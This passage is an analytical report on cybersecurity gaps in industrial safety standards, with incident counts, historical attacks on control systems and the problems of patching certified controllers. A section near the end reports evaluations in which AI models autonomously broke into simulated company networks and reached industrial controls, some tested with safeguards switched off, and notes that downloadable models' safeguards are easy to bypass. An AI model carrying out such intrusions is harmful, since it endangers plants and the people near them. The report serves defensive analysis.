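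One manufacturer told the researchers that several customers wanted to replace the assumed user, the person pressing the buttons, with a computer connected to the remote. The machine would respond to the same commands in the same way, but no operator would be watching the load.

Some manufacturers have issued fixes, but to install them, someone normally has to climb to the receiver on top of the machine, open its case and connect a cable. Sites that bought the equipment because it needs so little maintenance may not do this for years.

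### What ISO 10218 has required since 2025

Quarta and colleagues found no robot safety standard that explicitly dealt with cybersecurity threats. In February 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218 for the first time since 2011, and both parts now include cybersecurity requirements. Part 1 covers the robot by itself, which it treats as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the robot application, meaning the robot with its tool, program and workpieces, and the robot cell, which is the application with its safeguards.

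In Part 1, ISO (2025) limits the new requirements "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts in detail. The manufacturer must now assess cyber threats and, if a threat may lead to a risk, take measures such as securing the communication interfaces, authenticating users and encrypting data. The instructions must describe the functions that prevent unauthorised access and the necessary organisational measures.

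These measures address the kind of weakness the 2017 study found, but how much a manufacturer must do depends on the threat assessment. A manufacturer who assumes that the robot will be on an isolated network may conclude that no threat leads to a risk, and then has little more to do. Another new clause requires checksums and identifiers for safety function settings. As with PROFIsafe, a checksum without a secret key protects mainly against accidental changes.

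The security clause is also short, at less than a page in each part, while Part 2 has 223 pages. A committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices, writing in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, calls the cybersecurity content limited and would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443, but was satisfied overall because it is controversial whether safety standards should cover security at all. The standard refers readers to the IEC's specification on security threats to machine safety functions, which refers them to IEC 62443. The committee is preparing more guidance on using Part 2, but ISO (2026) still lists that guidance as a committee draft.

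Of the mine vehicles, the radio-controlled cranes and the caged ABB arm, only the arm is clearly the kind of equipment Part 2 is written for. The standard does not apply to cranes or forklift trucks, and it does not cover the hazards of underground use or of robots moving on mobile platforms. According to ISO (2025), it deals with misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator".

The changes will also take time to reach factories. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Nelson Shea, who led the revision and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027 and thinks every manufacturer has gaps to fill before then. Robots already in use may keep running for many years. In Europe, an annex to CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025) relates the new edition to the outgoing Machinery Directive of 2006. None of this work shows how well a robot built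 to the new edition would resist an attack, because Hartmann and colleagues compared documents without testing any robots, and the two experiments are older than that edition.

### The integrator's job

An integrator is the person or company that combines a robot with its tool, conveyor, fences and other machines into a working installation. The integrator is usually the first to see the whole combination, and so the first who can analyse it. With radio remotes, according to Andersson and colleagues, integrators often supply the crane or hoist and configure what each button does.

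Many factories buy equipment and integrate it themselves. Nelson Shea warns that they may think Part 2 does not apply to them, but its requirements apply to any company that does the integration. A factory that connects its own robot to its own press therefore has to meet them and write the user manual for the combined system.

For that robot and press, the integrator would need a new system definition that includes both machines, the link between them and everyone who can access that link. The robot maker's instructions should state what access protection the robot has and what protection its surroundings must provide. The integrator can then check whether the factory provides it. If the robot maker assumed an isolated network and the factory has connected the cell to its production planning system, either the robot's protection or the factory's network has to change.

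The integrator can also remove a security dependency instead of protecting it, for example by wiring a stop button directly to both machines so that it does not rely on the press's controller or the network. Quarta and colleagues similarly suggest that robots have a switch, wired to the controller, that an operator must use before any critical change of state. Wiring costs more and is harder to alter later, but that difficulty is an advantage for the few signals that people's lives depend on.

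Carole Franklin, who directs robot standards at the industry association A3, describes what the new text requires in modest terms. In an interview for Spielman (2025), *Ensuring Safety and Compliance in Robotics Engineering*, she said that people rushing to connect everything should pause and make sure they are following good security practice. The advice is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who should pause when machines are connected later.

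Malm and colleagues describe why this is difficult. The manufacturer does most of the safety work on a machine before its first use. Security work involves the manufacturer, the integrator, the user and service companies at any point in the machine's life, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the whole. The researchers call for reassessing the security risks after every change of software or hardware. By then the integrator may have finished the contract and left, and the maintenance technician who adds a remote connection to the cell may never have seen the system definition.

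## How often cyberattacks on industry have caused physical harm

The Triton attack and the tests on robots and cranes injured no one, and they are little help in estimating how often attacks on industry injure people. Published counts often combine stopped production, damaged equipment, released substances and injured people, so a bottling plant that closes for two days because its ordering system is down can count the same as a wrecked furnace.

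Publicly reported cyberattacks on industry have caused many stoppages, a few cases of damaged equipment or released substances, and very few injuries. Stoppages are the hardest to interpret, because a safety function that works properly usually stops the process too.

### Two counts

The security company Waterfall and ICS STRIVE, a public database of incidents, publish a yearly count of cyberattacks with physical consequences. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 worldwide in 2025, 25% fewer than the 76 in 2024. The count covers only deliberate attacks that affected physical operations in manufacturing, building automation, heavy industry or critical infrastructure, including transport. The evidence must be public, and the team must agree with high confidence that the case qualifies.

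An attack counts even if it only delays production and never touches control equipment. For example, ransomware, which typically encrypts data until the victim pays, counts if it locks a company's office computers and the factory has to stop. The list includes attacks on Jaguar Land Rover, whose factories stopped for up to five weeks, and on a Norwegian newspaper that could not print one edition. Ginter writes in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025* that all 57 attacks "caused real-world damage", but this is true only if damage includes delays.

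In 55 of the 57 cases, the main reported outcome was a business or service stopping, slowing down or going wrong. In another, a container ship ran aground in the Red Sea because false satellite signals had disrupted its navigation. In the last, intruders opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and released an extra 497 litres of water per second for four hours into a river that can carry 20,000 litres per second. The list includes no injuries and no release of a hazardous substance.

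The publishers conclude that most of the 57 attacks were ransomware, though their appendix labels only 24 that way and lists 19 as unknown. The conclusion is probably right, because it requires only five of the unknown attacks to have been ransomware, and the report describes one of them as widely thought to have been.

Waterfall sells one-way gateways, and its report repeatedly recommends such hardware and links to the company's own products. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about its forecast that attacks will increase again in 2026 and 2027. The count is more trustworthy, because the publishers list every case and lead with a decrease, which does little to help sell the hardware.

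Dale Peterson, an industrial security consultant, praises the report for this but objects to its statement that attacks by states and hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) doubled. The combined number rose from 7 to 14, but state attacks fell from 6 to 3. In his view, the overall number of incidents "remained very small and largely unchanged" from 2022 to 2025. Simple statistics support this view, since chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 76 and 57 about one time in ten if attacks happened independently at a constant rate.

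Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues at the University of Bologna studied plants more like the reactor. Their *Analysis of Past Cybersecurity-Related Incidents in the Process Industry and the Like* (2020) covers 78 incidents in the chemical, petrochemical, energy and water sectors, drawn from scientific literature, the web and three databases on industrial accidents, security incidents and terrorism. Unlike Waterfall, they included accidental malware infections, which accounted for 34 of the incidents. The other 44 were intentional, and insiders carried out eight of those.

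The researchers sorted the incidents by their most serious effect:

- major accident: 2
- large economic loss without a major accident: 5
- shutdown of a process or part of one: 9
- infection of the control system without severe consequences: 28
- lost or corrupted data: 6
- minor trouble with office computers: 28

Both major accidents happened at pipelines and caused environmental damage and huge financial losses, but no deaths. One appears to be the 2008 explosion of the Baku–Tbilisi–Ceyhan oil pipeline, which the paper attributes to hackers. Other investigators dispute this, and if they are right, the study's count of major accidents drops to one.

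Three of the 28 infections without severe consequences caused systems that detect dangerous substances to malfunction. These incidents were the most relevant to safety functions. A gas detector that fails while nothing is leaking harms nobody, so a ranking by consequences puts the failure near the bottom.

| Outcome | Attacks in 2025 (57) | Process-industry incidents up to 2019 (78) |
|---|---|---|
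| Stopped or disrupted operations | 55 | 9 shutdowns |
| Damaged equipment | 1 possible case, the grounded ship | No separate category |
| Released substances | 1, water from the dam | 2 pipeline accidents, one of them disputed |
| Injured people | 0 | No deaths in the major accidents; no separate category for injuries |

*Analysis of Cybersecurity-related Incidents in the Process Industry* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the Bologna study, extended the database to 82 incidents.

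Some attacks on control equipment have injured people but do not appear in these samples. In 2008, a teenager in Łódź, Poland, used a modified television remote control to switch tram points, derailing four trams and injuring twelve people.

A year without injuries is also weak evidence of low risk. If each of the 57 attacks had independently had a 5% chance of injuring someone, the chance of no injuries would still have been about one in twenty. Many of these attacks affected only office computers, so the year is even weaker evidence about the risk from attacks on control systems.

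### Five attacks on control systems

In early 2000, a man sent false radio commands to the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia. He had worked for the contractor that installed the system, and the council had turned him down for a job. Over about two months he interfered with pumps and alarms, and roughly 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. This is the clearest case of a cyberattack releasing a harmful substance. The attack probably did not involve a certified safety function, since public accounts mention none and he only had to misuse the ordinary controls.

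Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by changing their speed while the operators saw normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. According to Ralph Langner, a German control-system security specialist, an earlier version interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. That system's main purpose was to keep fragile machines running, and it is unknown whether anyone had certified it.

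In 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reported that intruders had used deceptive emails to get into the office network of a steelworks, which it did not name, and then moved on to the production network. Control components failed one after another until staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage. The failed shutdown suggests that a safety function did not work, but it is unknown whether there was a certified one or whether the intruders bypassed it.

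In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed attacks on three Iranian steel companies. It published a video in which workers leave an area shortly before machinery spills molten steel and a fire breaks out. One of the companies, Khuzestan Steel, stopped production, but its chief executive said the attack had failed. The group said it had taken care not to hurt anyone, so the absence of injuries may be due to the attackers' choice rather than the plant's protection. The role of any certified safety function is unknown.

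On 29 December 2025, attackers whom Ginter and colleagues identify as Russian disabled control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites. They also attacked a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Their targets included protection relays, which disconnect electrical equipment when a fault occurs. The attackers logged in through a default account and deleted files that the relays needed to restart. It is unknown whether the relays' protective function was certified for functional safety. Power and heat continued to flow, and the wind and solar sites, even combined, were too small to affect the national grid.

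Ginter and colleagues call the Polish attack a near miss and leave it out of their count of 57 attacks. But their rule includes attacks that damage equipment, and they think this one probably left some devices permanently unable to start. On a stricter reading of the rule, it would be the 58th attack and the year's clearest case of damaged equipment.

### Incidents from the second half of 2026

*French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) reported in October 2026 that an attack had disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets. *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* (Okunytė, 2026) added in November that attackers had raised freezer temperatures to 50°C and that 13,000 European systems were still vulnerable. Pro-Russian hackers claimed responsibility, but that does not prove they did it.

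Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings that, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers linked to Moscow have attacked Western water facilities, factories and food companies, bursting pipes, spoiling food and starting fires. Russia coordinates volunteers who target utilities in 20 NATO states, according to another summary of Bloomberg's findings, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026).

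Burst pipes and fires are equipment damage, which is almost absent from Waterfall's list for 2025. These attacks cannot simply be added to a 2026 total, because Bloomberg's investigation covers several years. But they weaken the argument that physical damage requires a team like the one behind Stuxnet, since someone who can log in to a freezer's controls needs no special knowledge to choose a harmful temperature, such as 50°C.

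Attackers can also stop a power plant with little skill. Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* uses a four-day shutdown at a British plant to show how easily attackers can hit small utilities, and argues that a few basic defences can prevent such attacks. Nozomi has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells such defences. But Waterfall, which sells more elaborate ones, also blames the Norwegian dam incident on a basic weakness, controls that somebody had exposed to the internet.

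### Attacks that nobody reports or recognises

Ginter and colleagues are certain that their count is too low. They exclude cases they could not confirm and have little access to reports in some languages or from war zones. Companies increasingly disclose only the legal minimum, and regulators that receive fuller reports keep them confidential. In 2025, 65% of public reports did not explain how the attack had affected operations, so the team stopped publishing that breakdown. The Bologna database has a similar gap, with only 12 of its 78 incidents in Asia, the continent with the most process plants.

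Details of an attack can also appear long after the event. In August 2026, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Through APN* that Poland's computer emergency response team had just described another attack from 2025, in which hackers reached the control network of a heat and power plant through a private mobile data connection.

Ginter and colleagues doubt that many serious attacks stay hidden, because people notice when the power goes out. They also cite a survey of 330 respondents, 22% of whom had had a security incident within a year. Of those incidents, 15%, or about ten, had degraded or interrupted an engineering system, which Ginter and colleagues consider a small number.

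The survey's ten cases among 330 respondents amount to about 3% in one year. At that rate, just 10,000 industrial organisations worldwide would have about 300 cases a year, several times Waterfall's published count. The comparison is rough, because the survey includes employees' mistakes, minor disturbances and industries that Waterfall doesn't track, and people who have had an incident may be more likely to answer. Still, the survey is poor evidence that Waterfall's count is nearly complete.

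An attack can also go unrecognised. Specialists missed Triton at first even though they had intact controllers to examine. An explosion may destroy the controller or cut its power, which would erase malware held only in its memory, as Triton's was. An investigator who finds a mechanical fault, such as a stuck valve, may have no reason to look for an attack.

Nobody knows how many industrial accidents were caused by undetected cyberattacks, and there is no evidence that the number is large. Accidents that kill people are usually investigated thoroughly, so a missed intrusion is more likely to have caused a small fire or an unexplained automatic shutdown.

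### Whether layered protection explains the low numbers

The low number of injuries could also mean that protection works. If safety functions defeated most attacks, there would be many stoppages and few injuries, much as in the published record.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In the Bologna study, 28 of the 45 infections that reached a control system had no severe consequences. But 23 of the 45 were accidental, so nobody was trying to hurt anyone in those cases. Ransomware gangs also have little reason to cause an explosion, since they want a victim who can pay.

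In other cases, something besides a safety function limited the harm. At the Norwegian dam, the river was large enough to take the extra water. In Poland, the affected sites produced too little power to matter to the grid. Triton is the best-documented case of certified safety controllers putting a plant into a safe state during an attack, which they did because the malware had bugs.

Deciding between these explanations would require incident reports that record whether a safety function was called on, whether it acted and whether anyone had tampered with it. Neither Waterfall nor the Bologna team has a category for this. The low number of injuries is therefore weak evidence that certified equipment resists attackers, but it is also a reason not to claim that attacks regularly defeat the equipment.

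### The falling cost of breaking into a network

Past incidents are a poor guide to future risk if attacks are becoming easier to carry out. Early in 2026, Ginter and colleagues knew of no public case in which AI had independently attacked industrial automation, and they thought attackers' and defenders' tools were both improving gradually. But they warned that automated attacks could cause a sudden jump in incidents, as ransomware had around 2020.

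Since then, AI models have become much better at breaking into ordinary company networks. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test that two OpenAI models passed.

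Zero Energy, which took five months to build, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute did not plant a way in. The models started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. They had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the research department's Windows computers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools.

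*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

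Several test conditions helped the models:

- AISI tested them with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.
- Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- A Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer systems.

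Given these conditions, breaking into a real company would not necessarily cost $168. An alert defender might have stopped some of the runs, and users of the public version face the safeguards. On the other hand, the simulated network had none of the old equipment found in real networks, and industrial plants often have a lot of it.

The safeguards may also protect companies only for a while. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. The downloadable models' safeguards are easy to bypass. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, one of these models could match the December result between April and July 2027.

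Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) cites a more restrained view from the US agency CISA, that automated tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. If so, familiar defences such as disconnecting controls from the internet remain useful. But speed and scale matter for the reactor, whose owner could once assume that no capable group would spend a year on a medium-sized chemical plant. That assumption is weaker if much of the work costs a few hundred dollars.

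### From a network to an accident

After Triton, Dragos argued that an intruder needs detailed knowledge of a plant to cause physical damage. AISI's test did not measure that knowledge because Zero Energy has no reactor.

Another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the models tested then failed on the simulation's ordinary computer network, so the result revealed little about how well they could handle the controls. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview later completed the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

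A test on physical equipment came closer to a real plant. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes an experiment by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case, they got from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also adapted when blocked and moved equipment within minutes.

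This is strong evidence that unfamiliar control systems are no longer much of an obstacle to attackers. But causing an accident is harder than moving a valve, because an attacker would also have to defeat the reactor's independent trip and relief valve.

The Maroochy attacker already knew the equipment from his old job. Outsiders have to find this information, and easy network attacks could help them, because companies keep drawings, safety studies and lists of trip settings on office computers. An AI model that can get into those computers may also be able to read and combine the documents far faster than a person could.

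Rehearsing an attack may remain expensive for longer than the other steps. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested their malware on real centrifuges, whereas bugs in Triton tripped the controllers it was meant to take over. An attacker without a copy of the plant has to make the first full attempt on the real one, where a mistake can shut down the process and alert the staff. A simulation built from stolen documents might help, but it would have to predict how the reactor behaves outside its normal limits, where the plant's own engineers may have few measurements.

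## Why safety standards leave security mostly to others

Safety standards do not require strong protection against attacks, so easier attacks are a greater concern. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, requires very little protection. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, requires a security risk assessment but does not specify how strong the protection must be. Both refer engineers to IEC 62443, a series of security standards, for guidance.

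### Attackers in the hazard analysis

Ladkin collects the relevant clauses in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*. The scope of IEC 61508:2010 excludes requirements for security policies and security services, but under its clause on hazard analysis, engineers "shall" determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find such an action reasonably foreseeable, they "should" carry out a security threats analysis. If the analysis reveals threats, they "should" analyse the vulnerabilities and specify security requirements.

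In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An assessor needs evidence that the company has met every applicable "shall", and an unmet one counts against conformity. If the company has ignored a "should", the assessor can ask why and record a remark, but cannot refuse approval for that reason alone. A "shall" binds only companies that claim to follow the standard or that must follow it because a contract, regulator or law requires it. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use.

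The reactor's engineers must consider that someone might deliberately overfeed it. But overheating is already on their list of hazards, because a jammed valve could cause it too. They could write "sabotage" next to "jammed valve" in the column of causes, skip the threat analysis and still satisfy the wording of the clause. A strict assessor might object that they have identified a cause and done nothing about it. The company could reply that the standard only recommends the threat analysis.

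The clause has even less effect on the maker of a safety controller, who usually doesn't know what the controller will protect and so can't do the hazard analysis for the plant. The maker mainly uses the standard's hardware and software parts. According to Ladkin, the hardware part does not mention security. The software part requires the safety manual to describe any security measures the maker "may have" taken, so a maker who has taken none has nothing to describe.

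### The stricter rule for process plants

IEC 61511:2016 is firmer. A security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system (SIS) "shall" be carried out, and it must contain:

- a description of the devices it covers;
- the threats that could exploit vulnerabilities, including deliberate attacks and human error;
- the possible consequences and how likely they are;
- any further risk reduction needed, from design through to maintenance;
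- the measures taken against the threats.

The SIS design must then provide "the necessary resilience" against the risks found. Other clauses require access protection for changes to the safety program, and allow staff to switch write access on or off only through a documented process with security measures such as authentication.

An assessor who finds no security risk assessment can therefore report a nonconformity. A poor assessment is harder to reject, because the standard doesn't define how much resilience is necessary. One note to the clause allows the assessment to cover anything from a single safety function to every SIS in a company. Another note says that the plant's owner usually has the necessary information and that the duty "can be" the owner's.

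Ladkin does not think either standard's requirements would eliminate the weaknesses that Chatham House found in nuclear plants, such as default passwords and undocumented internet connections. IEC 61511 requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access. A plant might give access to its security guards because it already trusts them with the building. Guards who patrol in pairs can watch each other, but a guard may not be able to tell what a colleague is doing at a keyboard.

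Part 2 of IEC 61511 gives more practical advice. In its worked example, the plant requires written approval for access, marks safety equipment with coloured labels, keeps it in separate locked cabinets and allows no connection to the internet or phone lines. A software tool also records who changed the safety program and when, though staff would learn of a change only after it was made. These precautions are sensible, but because they are part of an example, a plant can conform to the standard without adopting them.

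### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC has spent years revising IEC 61508. In October 2022, Ladkin told other safety engineers that many people would be unhappy that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out" (*IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, 2022). Ladkin had worked on the revision but reduced that involvement in December 2019 over this issue.

The later drafts support the criticism, with one qualification. The 2025 draft of Part 1 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, which covers all relevant phases of the system's life. But the draft's scope excludes the precautions needed to keep unauthorised people from damaging functional safety. IEC also states in the scope that it is "essential that measures be taken" in every relevant phase if an assessment finds a foreseeable cybersecurity risk, but the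 statement doesn't specify any.

Voting on Parts 1 and 2 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's scope summary for the new Part 1 still limits requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis, and it omits the "essential" sentence. The summary for Part 2, which covers hardware, has the same limit. The final wording of the hazard analysis clause will determine whether the threat analysis becomes mandatory.

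The new edition still appeared to be unpublished in early December 2026. The catalogue entry dated after the vote listed it as in development, and the 61508 Association expects it in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

Under the 2025 draft, IEC 61508 applies to one class of AI software only "in combination with the additional requirements" of another technical specification. The committee could have handled security the same way, by requiring engineers to apply specified parts of IEC 62443. Instead, it mentioned IEC 62443 in notes, which do not contain requirements.

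### Two guides to using IEC 62443

The IEC has published two documents to connect safety work with IEC 62443. The more general is IEC TR 63069, published as IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019). It explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, and distinguishes a safety domain, where people follow IEC 61508, from a security domain, where they follow IEC 62443. A "security environment" is an area where all relevant security measures are in place and effective.

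For the reactor, security engineers would create this environment with measures such as a firewall and controlled access to the engineering workstation. Safety engineers could then analyse the trip inside it much as before. If a security measure might interfere with the trip, for example by delaying a message, the two teams would look for an acceptable compromise. The document also covers incidents. A team that disconnects a network to stop an intruder could also cut off something the plant needs to shut down safely.

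This is a practical way to divide the work, but it depends on the security measures actually being effective. If the firewall has a flaw, the safety analysis of the equipment behind it rests on a false assumption, and the safety team may not notice. The *Technical Guide* (2025) from BSI, the British standards body (not the German security agency with the same initials), lists "I can assume a perfect security boundary" among the assumptions engineers should challenge. It also warns safety and security engineers against assuming that the other field's work has been done perfectly.

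For machinery, IEC TS 63074 identifies which parts of IEC 62443 matter to safety functions and shows how each of the seven groups of security requirements could affect them. Limits on data flow, for example, could keep an office computer from reaching a press's safety controller. The specification also gives guidance on remote access, portable devices, and events that should prompt a new security risk assessment. The 2023 edition added a chapter on protection against corruption, a term that the European machinery law taking effect in January 2027 also uses.

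When IEC (2021) revised IEC 62061, it left specific security measures to an earlier version of TS 63074. TS 63074 in turn leaves the design of individual devices to other documents. An engineer who starts with the safety standard may therefore have to consult three or four documents before finding a concrete requirement.

"TR" stands for Technical Report, which collects information such as the state of the art and contains no requirements, so a company can ignore TR 63069 completely and still conform to IEC 61508. "TS" stands for Technical Specification, which can contain requirements, but a company has to meet them only if it claims to follow the specification or someone else obliges it to.

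In 2022, the IEC circulated a proposal to turn TR 63069 into a Technical Specification. Ladkin, who called the document "awful", thought the proposed text was not much different. The summary of the new IEC 61508 still refers to TR 63069 as a Technical Report. Changing its status alone would have made its weak guidance binding without improving it.

### Explanations for the gap

Hänninen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the limited scope of safety standards, which essentially cover failures and some foreseeable misuse. This is accurate but explains little, because the committee that chose this scope could have changed it. IEC 61511 is derived from IEC 61508, and many of the same people worked on both, yet IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment since 2016.

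Safety and security experts work in different groups, but this explains less of the gap between their standards than it first appears to, because the groups have always shared a parent committee. According to the 61508 Association, a single IEC subcommittee is responsible for both IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. Its parent committee also produced the security standard IEC 62443 and the guide to using safety and security standards together.

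There is better evidence that separating safety from security causes problems inside companies. According to BSI, the two fields developed largely incompatible assumptions, so people in either field may overlook a danger or leave it to the other. A security consultant wrote in Processing Magazine in February 2026 that companies commonly treat the security assessment in IEC 61511 as an IT matter. The IT department may know how an intruder could reach the safety controller, but not what happens to the reactor if the trip fails.

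Slow revision explains the 2010 text quite well. IEC (2010) published the second edition of IEC 61508 on 30 April 2010, a few weeks before researchers discovered Stuxnet and seven years before the Triton attack on safety controllers. The first edition dates from 1998, so the first gap between editions was about 12 years and the second will be at least 16. Both are longer than the ten years that Hänninen and colleagues call usual. IEC 61511 is not revised much faster. The set that IEC (2026) sold in February 2026 still contained the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment.

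But slowness cannot explain the third edition's limited coverage of security. Its drafters had years to consider Triton, and when they revised the treatment of security during that time, they decided to keep most of it out.

Hänninen and colleagues also think companies aim for approval and stop there. That would explain why companies do no more than the standard requires, but not why the standard requires so little. Stronger wording doesn't seem to be enough either. IEC 61511 has required companies to assess the security of their safety instrumented systems (SIS) since 2016, but according to Processing Magazine, cyber risks still rarely appear in their SIS risk assessments. The article was written by a consultant who sells such work, so it may overstate how much companies neglect these risks.

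Ladkin links the standards' wording to large companies' efforts to avoid responsibility and liability for security. According to Ladkin, people without expert knowledge shape much of the resulting politics, and most engineers who are not computer scientists have only a superficial knowledge of security. Ladkin recalls a senior safety engineer at a very large company telling colleagues that nothing effective could be done about Triton, which Ladkin considers plainly wrong.

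This account comes from one participant, Ladkin, who was on the losing side of the argument. Companies that build controllers have an interest in keeping security requirements out of the certificate, but some of their engineers may have believed that security belongs in a separate standard. The drafts are consistent with either motive, but they do show that the gap in the new edition is deliberate.

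### The case for keeping the fields separate

It makes sense for safety standards to leave security mostly to others, because failure rates are fairly stable but a controller's resistance to attack can change overnight. If IEC 61508 had included detailed security requirements in 2010, companies would still be following them in 2026, including any that attackers had learned to defeat.

The two fields also need different expertise. A safety assessor who can judge failure rates and voting arrangements may be unable to judge an encryption scheme, and might approve a bad one. If the safety standard repeated the security requirements in IEC 62443, the two versions would also tend to diverge.

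Hänninen and colleagues also warn that fully merging safety and security work could conflict with activities that the safety standards already prescribe, so companies couldn't use the merged approach until the committees had changed the standards. Their own method therefore works within the existing safety process.

These are strong arguments against copying IEC 62443 into IEC 61508, but much weaker ones against requiring safety and security teams to exchange results. IEC 61508 could require someone competent in security to analyze threats whenever an attack is reasonably foreseeable, and require the safety assessor to check that every threat to a safety function has an owner and a response. The technical details could stay in IEC 62443, where its committee can update them. IEC 61511 already does part of this, and safety assessors have not had to become security experts.

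The draft itself uses an outside specification for AI, which makes it harder to argue that a safety standard must either contain all the technical details of a subject or leave that subject optional.

### Patching a certified controller

The separation of safety from security causes the most trouble after a product has been sold. Suppose a researcher finds that a network message can crash a reactor's safety controller. The maker of an ordinary office program might fix such a flaw and send out an update within days, but a fix to the controller changes software that an assessor has examined.

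IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before the maker changes the software in a certified device. Even a small fix to the network software could delay a safety shutdown if the same processor handles both. The maker works out which functions the new code could affect, returns to the earliest stage of development that the change affects, and repeats the necessary reviews and tests. The assessor then has to examine the evidence and add the new version to the certificate.

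The reactor's operator has to decide when to install a security fix. Ireland's NCSC explains in *Securing Operational Technology* that updates may need the equipment maker's approval and that older systems may be hard to update automatically, so industrial equipment often stays vulnerable much longer than office computers. If the operator updates the controller only during a major shutdown every four years, a fix that becomes available at a random time will wait two years on average.

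The unpatched version normally keeps its safety certificate, because the certificate covers faults, and a newly discovered attack does not change the failure rates or fault test results. Until the assessor approves the patched version, a buyer who insists on a certified one may therefore get the version with the known security flaw.

Waiting for tests can be safer than installing a security patch immediately if the controller is on a well-isolated network and somebody has checked the isolation. An attacker may then be unable to send the dangerous message, whereas a faulty patch could disable the trip at every plant that installs it, because all the redundant channels would have the same fault. The operator can also block the message at a firewall while waiting.

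Makers can reduce the conflict by running the network software on a separate processor and ensuring that it cannot disturb the trip. The impact analysis for a network patch can then be much shorter. Makers can also agree in advance with the assessor on a quick procedure for small security fixes. The patch would still need testing, but both steps would shorten the time during which the certified version remains vulnerable.

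IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015) recommends a common format for makers and operators to exchange information about patches. It describes how makers prepare that information and how operators install the patches. This is also a Technical Report, so neither makers nor operators are required to follow it.

Processing Magazine describes old controllers that cannot be updated and that hardly anyone monitors. Their owners can only protect them with external safeguards or replace them, and the safety certificates do not specify when to do either.

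### Maker, integrator and operator

Getting a patch to the reactor depends on several companies, and so does most other protection, because none of them has all the necessary information. The table shows a sensible division of the work, with the parts of IEC 62443 most relevant to each company.

| Who | What they know best | Main security tasks | Parts of IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The controller's design and software | Develop it securely; fix flaws; explain how to configure it and what protection it needs | 4-1, 4-2 |
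| Integrator | How the controller connects to everything else | Divide the system into protected zones; check that they meet the makers' conditions | 2-4, 3-2, 3-3 |
| Operator | The process, the site, the staff and later changes | Assess the risk; control access; install patches; watch for intrusions | 2-1, 2-3 |

This division of responsibility works only if information passes between the companies in both directions. IEC TS 63074 illustrates this for the design and use of a machine. The maker has to tell the integrator that the controller needs an isolated network, for example, and the operator has to tell the maker about suspicious behaviour. BSI wants operators to take responsibility for the whole system, but also wants manufacturers to be open about how new and complex their products are.

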